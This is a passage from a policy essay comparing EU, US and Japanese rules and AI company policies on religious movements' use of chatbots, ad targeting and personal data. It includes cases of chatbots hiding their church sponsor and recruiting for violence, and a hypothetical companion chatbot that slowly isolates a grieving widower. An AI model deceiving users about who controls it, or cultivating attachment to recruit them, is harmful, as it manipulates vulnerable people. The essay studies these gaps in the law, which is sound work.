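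JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) gives maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking the bans, and €15 million or 3% for breaching the transparency rule. The Commission announced no cases when enforcement began. Its AI Office handles systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and those built into the largest platforms. National authorities, some of which had been slow to get organised, would handle a church's chatbot that runs on another company's model.

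In its report, the Commission also considered whether to extend the list of bans. Most member states it consulted saw no need for changes, largely because nobody had yet enforced the existing bans. The Commission proposed to keep monitoring AI companions and mental health chatbots, and judged that a suggested ban on AI personas for political messaging did not meet the threshold. In 2026, lawmakers did add bans concerning child abuse material and sexual images made without consent. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that these took effect on 2 December.

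The evidence about advertising is better. AI Forensics' *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025) examined X's public archive of advertisements, which shows the keywords advertisers used. It found that major brands had targeted people by religious belief, health, politics and sexual orientation well after the Digital Services Act had banned platforms from showing ads targeted this way. Nine organisations complained to regulators on 14 July 2025, according to EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X* (2025).

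The Commission fined X €120 million that December, in the first decision of its kind under the Act. The grounds described in eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* are the misleading blue checkmark and the poor state of the advertising archive, not the use of sensitive data. X's archive did contain the keywords, but AI Forensics notes that Meta discloses only basic demographics, so the same investigation would not have worked on Facebook, where many churches advertise. The lack of similar findings about Meta is therefore weak evidence that it complies.

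A platform can also comply with a rule while much of the problem continues. *The DSA's Blind Spot* used pairs of fake TikTok accounts, one posing as a minor and one as an adult with the same interests. TikTok did not profile the minors for the advertisements it sells itself. But other promotional videos, such as those by influencers, matched the minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as TikTok's own advertisements matched the adults'. A movement that relies on popular members to post videos would also avoid the rules on advertising.

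In the United States, the FTC has acted mainly against sellers of data. In January 2024 it barred the broker X-Mode from selling sensitive location data, after alleging that the data could reveal visits to places of worship and medical clinics. Gloo dropped its data on addiction and mental illness without such an order. Japan has taken the strongest action against a single movement. In March 2025 a Tokyo court ordered the Unification Church to dissolve as a religious corporation because of decades of illegal fundraising. Members could still meet and worship, but the church would lose its legal status and tax benefits. The court applied an older law on religious bodies, not the 2022 law.

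### Three cases

The table applies these rules to the grief advertisement, the hidden sponsor and the extremist.

| Case | European Union | United States | Company rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named church advertises beside searches about grief | Legal | Legal and constitutionally protected | Google allows it, but not personalised advertising based on bereavement |
| A chatbot offers grief support and hides the church behind it | Must say it is AI and who controls the data; banned if deception is likely to cause significant harm | A person it harms may be able to sue for fraud | OpenAI and Anthropic ban deception |
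| An extremist uses a chatbot to recruit for violence | A crime, and probably banned under the AI Act | A crime if it incites imminent violence or knowingly supports a listed foreign terrorist group | Banned by the main AI companies |

Data protection law does more than the AI Act to reveal the hidden sponsor, because an organisation that collects people's data must tell them who it is. But the name may appear only in a privacy notice that few people open, and a movement could set up a separate charity and truthfully give the charity's name instead. The Unification Church's recruiters in California used a similar method, inviting Molko to dinner through a group with its own name.

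The law on extremist recruitment is clearer for human recruiters than for AI. EU states must criminalise recruitment for terrorism, while American law protects general praise of violence unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Jonathan Hall, Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation, whom a chatbot tried to recruit, pointed out that only humans can commit terrorism offences. If a user creates a chatbot persona that later encourages violence in words no person wrote, it may be hard to say who is legally responsible.

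### What no rule reaches

Suppose a lonely widower finds a church's chatbot on his own. It tells him that it is an AI and which church runs it, and everything it says about the church is true. He talks to it every evening for a year. It remembers his wife's name, asks how he slept and occasionally mentions the Sunday service. By the end of the year, he has stopped calling his brother and joined the church.

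It is hard to find a rule that this breaks. He supplied the data himself and could have agreed to its use. The chatbot made no false statements, and loneliness is not a vulnerability that the second AI Act ban protects. Drifting away from a brother is sad but may not count as significant harm. A human volunteer could legally have done all of this, though probably for fewer people and not every night. To stop it, a legislature would have to limit how attached people may become to a chatbot, whatever the chatbot promotes, or forbid churches from offering companionship.

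The law also does little to restrict when a movement approaches someone. A movement may keep ordinary data, such as a change of address or marital status, and wait to contact a person until the month they seem most likely to agree. It might have to disclose where it got the data, and in some places it would need consent, but none of these laws sets a waiting period after a death or gives the bereaved a general right to be left alone.

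Hidden sponsorship would be easier to address. The EU already requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, and it could require the same of any chatbot that a movement uses to seek members. This rule would mainly burden unpopular groups. Greek Jehovah's Witnesses who identified themselves at the door in the 1980s risked arrest, and a ministry that talks to people in Iran has good reason not to put its name on everything.
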